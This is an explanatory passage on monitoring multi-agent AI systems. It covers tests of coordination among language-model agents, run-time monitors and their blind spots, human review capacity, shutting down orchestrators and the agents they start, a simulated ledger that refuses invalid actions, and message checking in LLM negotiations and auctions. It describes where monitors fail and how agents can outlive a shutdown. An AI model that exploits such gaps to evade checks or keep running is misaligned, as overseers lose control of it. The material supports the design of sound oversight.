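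Riedl therefore compares the score with scores from shuffled records. One kind of shuffle mixes up the agents' identities, which removes any stable division of roles. Another shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the coordination between them. The third pair's score would change little after the second kind, so the test would find no evidence of coordination. Riedl also examines pairs and triples of agents, since the main score can miss coordination when agents provide overlapping information.

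He applied these tests to a guessing game in which the agents' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of their group and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better if they respond differently from one another.

With plain instructions, the groups showed strong joint patterns over time but little coordinated alignment. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between the agents. They complemented one another in pursuing the target only when Riedl also told them to think about what others might do. Evidence of joint behaviour therefore doesn't show that the agents work well together, and Riedl doesn't claim that the groups outperform a single agent.

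The measure also needs enough data. Even if each guess is recorded only as high or low, two agents have four joint states in each round, and so 16 possible combinations across two consecutive rounds. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 such transitions. With so few observations, estimates of information tend to be too high, and Riedl uses several corrections to reduce this bias.

### What a monitor can see

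Tests can't cover every situation, so developers also use run-time monitors, which are programs that check whether a system satisfies stated properties while it operates. Unlike model checking, which examines every run of a model, a monitor examines only the current run, but it observes the real system.

Some group properties need only local information:

| Property | Information needed |
|---|---|
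| No two robots come within 20 cm of each other | Each robot's own distance sensor |
| No agent sends a message in the wrong format | The messages on each link |
| The swarm stays in one connected group | The links between all the robots |
| The agents together spend no more than 1,000 euros | Every agent's spending |

The first two hold for the whole group if they hold at every robot or link. Connection doesn't work this way because every robot can have a neighbour while the swarm is divided, as with the alpha algorithm.

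A designer can sometimes replace a global property with stricter local ones. If each of 20 agents may spend at most 50 euros, the total can't exceed 1,000, and no agent needs to track what the others have spent. But an agent that needs 60 euros has to stop even if the others have spent almost nothing.

Combining local reports into a global view can create errors when the reports are taken at different times. Suppose only one robot at a time may hold permission to enter a lift, and robot A passes this permission to robot B. A monitor that reads A before the transfer and B after it counts two permissions, while one that reads B before the transfer and A after it counts none. Chandy and Lamport showed in 1985 how to record a consistent state without stopping the system, provided that no messages are lost and that messages on each link arrive in the order they were sent. Their method is better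 at detecting lasting conditions, such as a deadlock, than brief ones.

When agents belong to different organisations, there may be no global view of the system. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring normally stop at its boundary, so a fault can pass from one organisation's agents to another's without either organisation seeing the whole path.

A monitor records only a finite part of a run, so it can't show that a liveness property, such as eventual reconnection, has been violated. Adding a deadline, such as reconnection within one minute, gives a property that the monitor can check.

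### What a monitor can do in time

Detecting a problem helps only if there is time to act. Suppose two robots drive towards each other, each at 1 metre per second. A central monitor reads their positions every 0.5 seconds, its command to stop takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and each robot needs 0.3 metres to brake. The gap between them may shrink by 1.4 metres before they start braking and by another 0.6 metres while they brake. The monitor must therefore stop any approaching pair that is within 2 metres. A sensor on each robot that reacts in 0.05 seconds need not trigger braking until the robots are 0.7 metres apart.

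People review actions much more slowly than agents take them. If 50 agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take 300 actions per minute. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds per action can check only 1% of them. Reid and colleagues suggest letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending only serious ones to people. They also recommend inserting known errors among the actions under review to measure how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.

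Stopping a group of agents also takes preparation. Shutting down an orchestrator may leave the agents it started running, so the shutdown command has to reach them as well. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits as a backup, so that agents cut off from their orchestrator eventually stop. A payment or data transfer to another organisation may be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason to check it beforehand.

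*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested checks of this kind in a simulated mining settlement. A shared ledger accepted or refused each attempted action according to the actual state of the simulated world. The experimenters disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, replaced all of it with a language model, and gave agents false information. Five properties held in every run tested. One of them was that the ledger never accepted the same work twice.

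The ledger protected the record but couldn't make the agents effective. Agents that trusted the false information wasted about 900 actions per run, all of which the ledger rejected. The evidence is limited to one simulated world, with three runs per condition in this part of the study, and no capable agent tried to bypass the ledger.

In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues gradually removed information about where evidence had come from. The system crossed a failure threshold while one of its health indicators improved. Developers should therefore test a monitor by introducing faults and checking that its readings change as expected.

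### Checking messages in a negotiation

A monitor that checks messages before delivery can also make results more consistent. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao had two language-model agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other the reverse. The best agreement gave each agent all of its preferred good, for a joint value of 400. An even split of both goods was worth 300, or 75% of the maximum.

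The agents negotiated under a fixed protocol, with or without a program that checked each message. If a message broke a firm rule, the program returned it to the sender. Each condition had 30 trials per model. The table gives the average share of the maximum value, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Model | Messages unchecked | Messages checked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
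| Llama 4 Scout | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

The averages barely changed, and chance could easily explain the differences. Checking mainly reduced variation, although the evidence for this is strong only for Llama 3.1, because the standard deviation for Llama 4 Scout fell so little that chance could explain it. If the results are roughly normally distributed, checking reduced the share of Llama 3.1's agreements worth less than 60% of the maximum from about 15% to 1.4%. This would matter to a company that needs to avoid very poor agreements, even though the average agreement was only slightly better than an even split.

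Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, which rewards honest bidding just as the payment rule for the delivery robots did. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the agent that valued it at 90 won in all 30 trials with each model. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid exactly 90. With Llama 3.1, the winner bid exactly 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

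A monitor that recorded only the winner would have rated the two models equally. Checking the format of the messages wouldn't have revealed the difference either, because 75 is a valid bid whatever the item is worth to the bidder. Albayaydh and Zhao could detect the difference because they had set the values themselves. It would affect the outcome if a rival bid its full value of 80, because the agent that valued the item at 90 would lose with a bid of 75.
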